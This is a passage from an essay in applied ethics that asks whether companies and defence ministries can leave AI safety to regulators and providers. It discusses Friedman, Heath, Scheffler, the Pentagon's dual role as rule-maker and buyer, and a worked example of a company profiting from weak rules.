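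A subscriber in the EU can leave most of the work of AI safety to regulators and providers. A multinational in the United States that tests models itself has much less excuse for doing so, because US rules are weaker and the company may know more about the models than the people who write the rules.

Relying on providers instead of regulators doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted safety frameworks that take competitors' conduct into account. A buyer who trusts either company's promises therefore depends partly on how its competitors behave.

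### When the rule-maker is also a buyer

The division of labour works badly when a government writes the rules for a market it also buys from. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, buys the AI models, and is usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful. Friedman complained that a socially responsible businessman would be "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", a description that fits a defence ministry in this position at least as well.

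An elected government has a mandate that a company lacks, which answers part of Hussain's worry. But legislators normally debate a law in public before they pass it, while a ministry and a provider negotiate a contract in private, as the dispute over Anthropic's military terms showed. A ministry that uses its purchasing power to remove a limit on surveillance would fail Hussain's condition that the process be representative and deliberative, and so would a provider that insists on the limit. Both would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if the legislature decided.

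Europe has a similar problem. The governments that agreed to the AI Act's military exemption also command the armed forces that benefit from it. There may be good reasons to regulate armies separately, but a European defence ministry can't cite the Act as a reason to leave safety to others.

A ministry can defer only to a body it doesn't control, such as a parliament, a court, or an inspector with security clearance who doesn't report to the department buying the model. Where no such body sets limits, the ministry has to accept the provider's limits or write equally strong ones into the contract.

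### Profiting from weak rules

Suppose a company saves $1 million a year because the law lets it use an AI model with weak safeguards. The model's expected harm to outsiders is $3 million. The company obeys the law, has never lobbied against a stricter one, and says that safety is the government's responsibility.

Friedman would probably let it keep the money because, in his view, people who want stricter rules should first persuade a majority. But polls already show wide support for safety rules. That makes it hard to argue that the public has considered stricter rules and rejected them, though polls can't settle what a law should contain.

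Heath would not accept the excuse, because the company is profiting from a market failure. Samuel Scheffler would not accept it either. He defends the division of labour as a way to accommodate different values, but in his symposium with Véronique Munoz-Dardé he writes that it is "not an apology for economic self-interest". The division frees people from constantly correcting the system because someone else is correcting it. If nobody is, the company's freedom is no longer justified on those grounds.

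Competition gives the company a better defence. If it alone gives up the $1 million, its rivals can undercut it and take its customers, and if they use the same model, outsiders will still suffer most of the $3 million in harm. This may excuse the company from switching alone, particularly if switching would put it out of business. But it doesn't excuse the company from supporting a rule that also binds its rivals, since that wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. The company should also check what its trade association is asking for, because its membership fees may pay for a campaign against a rule it publicly supports.
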